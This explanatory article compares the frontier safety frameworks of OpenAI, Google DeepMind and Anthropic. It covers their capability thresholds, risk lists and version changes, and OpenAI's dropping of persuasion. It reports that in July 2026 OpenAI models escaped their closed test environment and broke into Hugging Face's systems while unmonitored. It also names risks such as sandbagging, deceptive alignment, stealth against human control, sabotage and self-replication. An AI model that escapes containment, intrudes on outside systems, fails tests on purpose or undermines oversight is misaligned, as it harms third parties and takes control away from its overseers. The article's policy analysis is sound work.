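# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ on persuasion, cyber, nuclear and autonomy risks

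## What safety frameworks are and how the three developers' lists of risks changed

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out which severe risks it tests its models for and what it does when a model becomes dangerous enough. The developer publishes and revises the policy, and its own leadership decides when a model has reached that point. Frameworks apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, and to harm on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Companies deal with smaller harms through usage rules and ordinary product safeguards.

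Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks began as voluntary policies. OpenAI (2023) presented the first version of its framework as one way to keep safety promises it had made that July. Before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on the framework again, under voluntary commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In its record of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) says it originally meant the policy as an example other companies might draw on. Laws have since begun to require similar documents, and OpenAI addresses those requirements in a separate compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

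In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes what these policies share, including conditions for halting development, testing that does not understate what a model can do, a timetable for the tests, some form of oversight and a procedure for updates. METR also warns that each policy takes its own approach to managing risk, and one of the differences is which risks they list.

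### What a capability threshold sets in motion

Safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A threshold is a description, written in advance, of something a model could do, or help a person do, that would make severe harm more likely. The developer tests its models against the description and must apply certain safeguards if a model matches it.

OpenAI has two thresholds for each risk it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

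OpenAI's model Astra is an example. One way for a model to count as Critical for cyber attack is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It had therefore acted on the possibility alone, more than three weeks before the formal finding. Its measures were somewhat milder than its written rule for a Critical model, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified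 safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. In August, some Astra training continued under the tighter security.

People decide whether a model has reached a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reads the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets "alert thresholds" a little below them to give itself time to prepare. Once a model reaches a CCL for misuse, Google wants a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model to outsiders. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that such assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

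Anthropic has had the same difficulty. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that the model had done so. Rather than rely on that judgement alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which its policy required only for models above the threshold.

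These procedures apply only to risks that have a threshold, which OpenAI calls Tracked Categories. OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which are possible severe risks that do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. For these it promises to work on threat models and better tests, and to share summaries of its findings where it can. Some Research Categories lead to further requirements, such as different tests for a model that might deliberately fail its safety tests, but none has its own High and Critical levels. When a company moves a risk from one list to the other, or off both, it changes what it has promised to do.

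### How the lists changed

The table lists the main versions of the three frameworks and the changes to their risk domains, meaning the areas of possible harm that each framework covers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "AI R&D" and "machine learning R&D" both refer to models that speed up or automate AI research.

| Developer | Version | Change to the risk domains |
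|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 (beta) | Starts with cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy |
| OpenAI | April 2025 (2) | Drops persuasion. Splits CBRN: biological and chemical stay tracked, nuclear and radiological become a Research Category. Splits model autonomy: AI self-improvement stays tracked, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication become Research Categories. Adds two Research Categories: sandbagging (deliberate failure on tests) and undermining safeguards |
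| Google DeepMind | May 2024 (1.0) | Starts with autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 (2.0) | Drops autonomy; widens biosecurity to CBRN; adds deceptive alignment (a model that hides aims of its own) |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 (3.0) | Adds harmful manipulation; renames deceptive alignment as misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 (3.1) | Merges misalignment with machine learning R&D |
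| Anthropic | September 2023 (1.0) | Starts with catastrophic misuse and autonomous capabilities, replication among them |
| Anthropic | October 2024 (2.0) | Sets thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI R&D, which takes the place of autonomous replication |
| Anthropic | May 2025 (2.2) | No change |
| Anthropic | February 2026 (3.0), with revisions in April and May 2026 (3.1 to 3.3) | Narrows CBRN to chemical and biological weapons |

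OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks in April 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, an overlapping risk, to its own.

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its four risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and that the list would probably have to grow. Sixteen months later it tracked three categories and listed five more as Research Categories. Whether the list is better described as shrinking to three or doubling to eight depends on how much weight a Research Category deserves.

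OpenAI also moved some risks to other categories, which can look like removing them. The 2023 persuasion category included tests for deception and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. In 2025 OpenAI listed deception under the category of undermining safeguards, as something a model might do to its overseers. It listed social engineering under long-range autonomy, as a step in an attack that a model carries out by itself. OpenAI completely removed the concern that a model might change the minds of people at large. It also split up the model autonomy category, which had originally combined replication with AI research. By 2025 OpenAI was treating these as separate risks with separate tests.

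Anthropic has issued more versions of its framework than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but most of them did not change which risk domains it covers. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a second CBRN threshold, covering help to moderately resourced state programmes, and split the AI R&D threshold in two. Version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders the company's security standard must protect against. In spring 2026, version 3.1 clarified a definition, and version 3.2 gave more review powers to the trust that helps oversee the company.

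The developers also differ in how much they explain these changes. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks the company moved and where it moved them, and the framework itself gives about a paragraph of reasons for each. Google DeepMind's change log describes the changes in version 3.1 but gives only dates for the three versions before it, so readers have to compare the texts to find out when harmful manipulation was added. Anthropic annotates most of its versions, but its notes do not state that nuclear and radiological weapons were removed. Readers have to infer this from the wording, which changed from a threshold for "CBRN development" in March 2025 to one for "novel chemical/biological weapons production", which Anthropic was revising by May 2026. The narrowing most likely came with version 3.0, which Anthropic calls a comprehensive rewrite, since its notes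 on versions 3.1 and 3.2 mention no such change.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's list may be about to change again. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, which by then also had the Astra finding, told reporters on 18 August that it was changing its safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023.

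OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is more guarded. In it, OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework and says it needs a broader approach that extends beyond the current one, but gives no date and does not mention adding or removing a risk. The announcement is about control over models still in training, through isolation from the internet, closer monitoring and stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) helps explain this emphasis. It reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

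In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level, though it did not commit to doing so. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical on 1 September 2026, it still linked to the April 2025 framework.

The evidence from the autumn points to a text that OpenAI was still using while it worked on something else:

- On 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company set out early guidelines for the safety documentation it wants before a training run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify them.
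- On 5 November it released a model for security specialists and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A Russian report, The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, explains the rating in terms that match the April 2025 definition in substance.
- Around 1 December it called on other leading developers to agree on shared capability thresholds, as reported in РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. That is a proposal to the industry, separate from OpenAI's own framework.

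OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk: From training to deployment*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the safeguards OpenAI applies as a model moves from research to release. It is easily mistaken for the finished rewrite, but it does not specify which dangers OpenAI tracks or how capable a model must be before OpenAI has to act. It covers three stages: research inside sealed environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Later it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

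No new Preparedness Framework was known by early December 2026, so version 2, from April 2025, is still the one to judge OpenAI's decisions against, although the company itself regards it as due for change.

The three companies describe similar dangers but list different ones, and the differences are harder to explain because the companies don't work in isolation. Google DeepMind cites OpenAI's April 2025 announcement and Anthropic's record of versions among the documents that inform its own framework. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for inclusion, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI also still treats manipulation as a danger, naming it among the risks in the compliance framework, which came out about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

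## How to tell whether a framework covers a risk

OpenAI's framework mentions cyber attack, nuclear weapons and persuasion, but treats each differently. If a model becomes capable enough at cyber attack, OpenAI must stop developing it. On nuclear weapons, OpenAI has promised research. The framework mentions persuasion only to explain why OpenAI left it out. Whether the framework covers nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether a promise of research counts as coverage.

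It is more useful to ask what the developer must test, what it must report, and what it must do if a model turns out to be dangerous. The answers fall into roughly seven grades, based on what the developer has promised. Its conduct can be stricter or milder than the written rule. OpenAI's handling of Astra, for example, was milder.

### Seven grades, from strongest to weakest

A framework covers a risk most strongly when it sets a threshold that can stop development, and OpenAI's Critical level is the clearest example. OpenAI must run automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and on any agent that substantially advances the frontier, even if only its own staff will use it. If it expects severe risk before release, it also chooses a point during development to run tests. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or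 having experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its testing, the results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact them.

A Critical rating halts development, but OpenAI itself sets the standard for resuming it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on version 2, points out that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. A Critical rating also doesn't rule out release. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber that rating and released it to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported.

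Anthropic has made a similar promise that applies in fewer cases. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, commits the company to delaying development only if a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research and one of two conditions holds. Either Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is about to, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause. None of the four risks in this comparison triggers the delay by itself, but once the delay applied, Anthropic would have to address catastrophic harm in general, which could include cyber attack.

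Other thresholds require safeguards before release but let development continue. OpenAI's High level mostly works this way. A High rating for cyber attack calls for security and release safeguards, and also for protections against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, cyber is the only category that calls for protections against misalignment.

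Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for misuse have much the same effect. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first outside release. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version's capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release, and it may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A model at a CCL needs safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and a safety case, and a governance body must accept the remaining risk before release. Google's promise to report is weaker than OpenAI's, because Google only "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

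Google makes further development conditional only on securing the model's weights, the learned numbers an attacker would need to run a stolen copy. It recommends a security level for each CCL. But it can accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because other companies protect similar models to the same degree, so this condition is much weaker than OpenAI's halt.

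Both companies also allow themselves to do less when another developer's safeguards are weak. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google may consider weak safeguards on other public models when it estimates how much risk its own release adds, and it sets no similar conditions.

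Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory. It describes the research as young and warns that it may change the threshold substantially. Google expects all its thresholds to evolve, but it is less confident in this one. On paper the label changes little, since the same process of testing, safeguards and safety case applies to every misuse CCL, and Google recommends the same security level for manipulation as for cyber attack. But a developer that has already called a threshold provisional will find it easier to change that threshold when a model gets close to it.

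A developer can also set a lower threshold for lesser harm, as Google DeepMind did in April 2026 with its Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). One covers help with CBRN attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. Google tests for both and must judge the remaining risk acceptable before release, but it doesn't have to make a safety case. For stealth, it also reassesses the risk periodically and considers high-risk uses inside the company as well as outside. A model will normally reach a lower threshold before a full one, so for CBRN, where Google has both, the lower threshold should bring in safeguards earlier.

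Research lists, such as OpenAI's Research Categories, are a grade below thresholds. OpenAI reviews each category periodically and gives the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which considers whether to recommend a change. The framework also lists a "potential response" for each category. For autonomous replication, it is to make the risk a Tracked Category, and for nuclear and radiological weapons, it is to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI does not promise to test for either risk at each release, and it has not described a result that would oblige it to hold a model back. It does somewhat more than this grade requires on nuclear weapons, because it builds its models to refuse high-risk requests about making weapons and tests those refusals. These tests measure whether a model will help, but not how much it could help if someone got past the refusal.

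Some risks are covered only in a separate document, such as a usage policy or a compliance framework. OpenAI handles persuasion this way. It bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigates influence operations, and prohibits political manipulation in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. None of these measures is tied to a capability level, so they don't require OpenAI to do more when a model gets better at persuading.

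A usage policy mostly tells customers what they may do, and the developer enforces it after release. A compliance framework sets duties for the developer itself, but these can be light. OpenAI's compliance framework includes harmful manipulation but sets no levels for it, and favours monitoring after release over testing beforehand. When OpenAI (2026) published this framework on 28 May 2026, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

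If none of a developer's documents mentions a risk, the developer has promised nothing specific about it, but its general precautions may still help. In its November 2026 account of safety from training to deployment, OpenAI describes cutting its research systems off from the internet and monitoring all internal use of frontier models that involves tools. Those measures should make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere, however OpenAI's framework classifies self-replication. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must discuss the threats named in its policy and may discuss others.

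### Where the four risks stand

The table shows the highest grade each risk has under OpenAI's version 2, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Anthropic's version 3.4.

| Risk | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Can stop development | Safeguards before release | Other documents at most |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research list | Safeguards before release | Other documents at most |
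| Persuasion or harmful manipulation | Other documents only | Exploratory threshold | Other documents at most |
| Autonomous replication | Research list | Other documents at most | Other documents at most |

"Other documents at most" means that the framework gives the risk no status, so only other documents could cover it. For matters outside its framework, Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy, its research on societal impacts and separate compliance frameworks, but it doesn't list which risks each of them covers. Google refers more loosely to its wider safety practices. The frameworks alone are therefore not enough to distinguish the two weakest grades.

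Only four of the twelve cells contain a threshold, and three of those are Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has no threshold for any of the four risks, but it has thresholds for other dangers: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. These can overlap with the four risks. For example, a model that could sabotage its developer's work unnoticed might also be able to copy itself. Google's threshold for stealth overlaps with replication in the same way. A risk counts as covered in the table only where the developer names it.

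### Common misreadings

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use some of the same terms for different things. An OpenAI Tracked Category is a risk domain with its own High and Critical thresholds, and it is the highest status OpenAI gives a risk. A Google Tracked Capability Level is a single threshold for harm below the severe level. Reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold can halt development, while Google's Critical Capability Level (CCL) is closer in effect to OpenAI's High. If OpenAI rated one model Critical for cyber attack and Google found that another had reached its cyber CCL, the two models would not necessarily be equally dangerous. Google calls a threshold for manipulation "exploratory", while OpenAI's compliance framework applies the word to manipulation without setting a threshold.

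A category that combines several risks can hide uneven testing. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one Tracked Category and promises safeguards against both, but it prioritizes biological tests, because biological weapons could do more harm, and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. A model that was unusually good at chemistry and mediocre at biology might therefore look safer than it was. OpenAI's compliance framework has a wider gap. Its CBRN heading includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the top two of its three levels describe only chemical and biological threats. Readers can check whether a combined category covers a particular risk by reading the wording of the threshold and finding out which tests the developer ran.

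Anthropic's policy is easy to misquote because, beside each threshold, it lists both what Anthropic plans to do itself and, in a separate column, what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are often more demanding, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them alone, so quoting them as its own commitments is a mistake. For example, for models that could help a well-funded team produce novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry provide a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not cause catastrophe by misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to advise policymakers on detection and response.

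Other mistakes come from outdated lists of risk areas. On 10 August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* named harmful persuasion among the risk areas in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had removed it sixteen months earlier and says in the current text that persuasion does not fit the criteria. The error is hard to spot because the other areas in the article (cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement) are correct for version 2.

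ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policy documents, says OpenAI's compliance framework contains a passage that scores models from low to critical on risks including persuasion and autonomous replication, and rules out deploying any model that scores critical. But the risk chapter of that framework uses numbered tiers and has none for manipulation. OpenAI had also dropped the low and medium levels from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and its release of GPT-6 Cyber seems inconsistent with a ban on deploying Critical models.

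## What each developer says a risk must meet to be included

OpenAI publishes a list of criteria for deciding which risks to track, Google DeepMind describes a method, and Anthropic describes the scope of its policy in a few sentences. Someone who thinks OpenAI was wrong to drop a risk can therefore argue that the risk meets each criterion, while a critic of Google DeepMind or Anthropic has much less to argue against.

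### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If OpenAI concludes that a capability presents a real risk of severe harm, it can designate that capability a Tracked Category or a Research Category. To be tracked, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

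OpenAI counts a risk as plausible if someone can identify a chain of causes through which frontier AI would lead to severe harm. It sets no minimum likelihood, so this criterion is fairly easy to meet. It counts a risk as severe if the capability has a plausible threat model (an account of who would cause the harm, and how) that ends in severe harm. A risk that meets one criterion will nearly always meet the other.

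OpenAI counts a risk as measurable if it can build or adopt tests for capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. Nobody can test a biological attack directly, so OpenAI tests whether a model can help with the steps towards one, from the first idea through acquiring materials to release. A very dangerous capability can fail the measurability criterion because nobody has worked out how to measure it yet, and OpenAI gives that as one reason for putting a risk on its research list.

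An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline. The test also considers the outcome's scale, how much it costs to cause and what kind of person causes it, so a familiar harm can count as new if AI brings it within reach of more people. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help that lets novices make known weapons they couldn't make before. The fixed baseline date also helps OpenAI count small gains that add up over several models, which it could miss if it compared each model only with the one before.

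Finally, the severe harm must be felt immediately once the outcome occurs, or be inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy. A slow harm can therefore qualify if people can't undo it. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it considers the risk "potentially irremediable". If AI research accelerated rapidly, the company's methods for finding and controlling new dangers could develop too slowly to keep up, even if there was no severe harm at first.

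OpenAI makes a risk a Tracked Category only if it meets all five criteria. On a strict reading, OpenAI would not track a model's ability to help build a weapon that could kill millions if nobody could measure that ability. A risk that fails a criterion can still become a Research Category. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a capability as relevant only if it meets all five, which is true of Tracked Categories but not of the framework as a whole.

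OpenAI writes that it "may decide" to monitor a real risk of severe harm, but also that it treats a capability as tracked if the risk meets the five criteria. A risk that meets all five therefore has a strong case for being tracked, though OpenAI may still have discretion not to track it. OpenAI also puts some capabilities on the research list because they do not cause direct risks themselves, although they could weaken the safeguards against other risks. This reason is not one of the five criteria. One could treat it as part of plausibility, but OpenAI does not explain the connection.

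OpenAI added these criteria to its existing framework in April 2025, in the version that removed persuasion and moved nuclear weapons to the research list, so readers can't tell whether it chose the criteria or the changes first. OpenAI comes closest to applying every criterion when it discusses AI self-improvement, which it calls plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It also describes this risk as having severely harmful, hard-to-predict consequences, and has specific tests for it. It explains the other changes less systematically.

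### Google DeepMind's paths to severe harm

Google includes the domains where, according to early research, future models may be most likely to pose significant or severe risks. To identify them, it considers what its models can do, what they tend to do and what tools they can use, along with its internal lists of risks and outside research. Google says it continues to look for other domains.

For each domain, Google sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It first identifies the main foreseeable paths through which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. For example, if one path required a model to plan an attack, obtain materials and correct failed steps, a model that could do only two of these would not have the minimal set for that path.

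Google uses this reasoning to treat a model that reaches none of the thresholds as acceptable to develop and release, because the model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to severe harm. But if Google overlooked a path to harm that needed fewer capabilities, it could clear a dangerous model.

Like OpenAI, Google looks for a causal path to severe harm, and in its misuse thresholds it counts only the harm that a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. But Google does not require good tests before it includes a domain, as its exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation shows.

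Google does not require sudden or irreversible harm either. It considers the speed of harm later, when it recommends how well to protect a model's weights from theft. For harmful manipulation, it argues against very costly security because the harm is slower and social defences may be possible, but it still recommends the same level as for cyber attack. Google also includes indirect dangers, such as machine learning R&D, which could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general.

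Google's choice of domains is the hardest part to follow from outside. Choosing the domains where risks are "most likely" implies some sort of ranking, but Google's framework has no ranking or list of rejected domains. If a risk is missing, readers can't tell whether Google thought it was unlikely or too small, or hadn't studied it enough.

### Anthropic's priorities and its 2026 restructuring

To be included in Anthropic's policy, a risk must be catastrophic and among those the company prioritizes most. Anthropic says it did not design the policy to be comprehensive. It defines "catastrophic" only loosely and gives no rule for ranking the risks.

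Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to state the criteria Anthropic used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. The policy itself does not contain these criteria.

Anthropic's entry on automated research gives some idea of how it chooses risks. The entry covers AI as well as fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, where very fast progress could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because current systems are probably strongest there and the field is easier to assess. Anthropic adds that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other listed threats. Ease of assessment is similar to OpenAI's measurability criterion, but Anthropic uses it to decide where to test first, not which risks to include.

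Anthropic's best-known argument about the policy explains why it dropped an earlier promise, not how it decides which risks to include. Before February 2026, it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with the present split between company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on many developers. If one paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

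In its announcement of the change, Anthropic also gave more practical reasons:

- Capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
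- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research organization, which said that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but said this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

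These are reasons for promising less, but they do not explain which risks the policy should cover. Someone could agree that total risk depends on many developers and still want cyber attacks in Anthropic's table. If anything, the restructuring made it easier to add risks, because the industry recommendations do not bind Anthropic and listing a risk now commits it to less. Anthropic's announcement does not explain why the list stayed short.

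Another weakness of the argument about other developers is that any developer could use it to justify going ahead. Anthropic has set some limits on its own use of the argument. It must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the oversight trust must approve the report.

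### How much harm counts

The three developers also mean different things by severe or catastrophic harm, and compare their models with different baselines.

| Developer | Harm that counts | Scale given | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Tools of about 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Severe harm, with lower thresholds for significant harm | None | For misuse, a world without generative AI |
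| Anthropic | The most severe harms, such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems | No general figure; for novel weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's definition is the most concrete, and its bar looks lower than Anthropic's. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but in most cases it would not threaten humanity's existence or destabilize global systems. Anthropic compares novel weapons to COVID-19, which killed millions. Anthropic's bar for known chemical and biological weapons may be lower, because it requires only "serious potential for catastrophic damages" for them.

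OpenAI does not say whether the deaths or losses in its figures must come from a single event, or over what period to count them. It also mentions only bodily harm and economic loss, so persuasion that damaged an election or public trust would count only if it led to enough of either. Anthropic's wording leaves more room for political harm, provided that it is extreme.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems also covers sabotage that would make a global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely, even if the catastrophe came much later.

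Google puts some risks below the severe level but does not say what separates significant harm from severe harm. Its misuse CCLs refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. On that reading, many likely but modest losses could count as much as one unlikely disaster, but Google does not say whether it adds up losses this way.

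### How financial fraud would fare

Financial fraud is a useful neutral example because none of the three developers lists it as a separate domain. In a hypothetical case, a small gang uses a model to run convincing investment scams in dozens of languages, with thousands of conversations at once. Over two years, the gang takes $10,000 from each of 20 million people, or $200 billion in total.

The fraud would fit most of OpenAI's criteria fairly well. It is plausible, since the path from the model to the victims' money is easy to describe. It is severe if OpenAI adds up the losses, but not if it counts each scam separately. It is probably net new, because a gang in 2021 would have needed an enormous staff to hold so many conversations. It is less clearly measurable. Researchers could test how often a model persuades volunteers to hand over play money, but real losses also depend on banks,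 payment systems and the police.

The last criterion is the main obstacle to including this fraud. Each victim loses money at once, but the $200 billion builds up over two years, during which banks could delay suspicious payments and police could break up the gang. If the outcome is the whole two-year fraud, it is neither sudden nor beyond remedy, so OpenAI would not track it. If the criterion were met just because victims feel the harm once they have lost the $200 billion, it would exclude little besides delayed harms, such as a slow poison.

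If the gang instead used the model to trick bank staff into transferring the same $200 billion in one weekend, the harm would be immediate and the fraud might meet all five criteria. OpenAI could still make the slow version a Research Category or leave it to its usage rules.

Google would not exclude the fraud for its slow pace, but whether it would include the fraud is harder to predict. Google would have to decide whether fraud was one of the most likely sources of severe harm and which capabilities the fraud required, perhaps including the ability to keep up a deception for weeks. Because Google gives no figure for severe harm, an outsider can't say whether $200 billion is enough.

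Google might not need a new domain either. Its threshold for harmful manipulation covers models that can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in certain "high stakes contexts". The framework does not list these contexts, but they might include investment decisions. If Google thought the harm was significant but not severe, it could add a Tracked Capability Level (TCL) for fraud. It has said it may add TCLs for more risks.

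The fraud would probably fall short of Anthropic's definition. A $200 billion loss is well under one percent of annual world output, and global systems would likely keep working if the loss were spread in small amounts across millions of people. That could change if people lost confidence in banks or electronic payments. Even then, Anthropic would have to decide that fraud was among its highest-priority catastrophic risks.

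### What an outsider can check

Net new is the easiest of OpenAI's criteria to check, because there is a historical record of what people could do with the tools of 2021. The severity criterion gives shared figures to judge a risk against, but people still have to forecast the harm. Outsiders can help settle whether a risk is measurable by building a good test, since OpenAI can adopt tests developed by others. People must then judge whether the test tracks the harm closely enough.

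Plausibility is easy to argue for and hard to disprove because it requires only a possible pathway. The last criterion depends heavily on how someone describes the outcome, as the fraud example shows. A critic therefore needs to know which outcome OpenAI had in mind before arguing about whether the harm is sudden or has a remedy. This can be difficult to find out because OpenAI does not publish a result for each criterion.

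Requiring a risk to meet all five criteria also favours exclusion, because OpenAI has to find only one that the risk fails, while a critic has to show that it meets every one. If they disagree, OpenAI decides. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it. The board can reverse those decisions.

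Outsiders can check whether Google treats similar risks alike. For example, Google includes harmful manipulation even though the harm happens more slowly, so it could not consistently exclude fraud for being slow. It could still exclude fraud as less likely or less harmful, and its framework gives outsiders little basis for disputing either judgement.

Outsiders can check whether Anthropic's Risk Reports state its criteria and cover the threats in its policy, but they cannot tell from the policy whether Anthropic has ranked the risks correctly. An external reviewer with access to the nearly complete report could question its reasoning, including the choice of threats. But Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and omits from its public version information needed to judge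 the risk.

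## Persuasion: why OpenAI removed it and Google DeepMind added it

In December 2023 OpenAI promised not to release a model that was too good at persuading people. It withdrew the promise in April 2025, and Google DeepMind made a similar one that September. Each company gave its reasons in about a paragraph, so any account of those reasons depends largely on how one reads a few sentences.

### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

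OpenAI's 2023 framework covered the risk that a model's output, whether a fixed text or a conversation, would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a long personal conversation or a polished podcast. OpenAI was mainly worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill with almost no effort or money, so OpenAI rated models by the kind of human persuasion they could match.

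| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content as persuasive as a low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Content as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams, as if someone had hired a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
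| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
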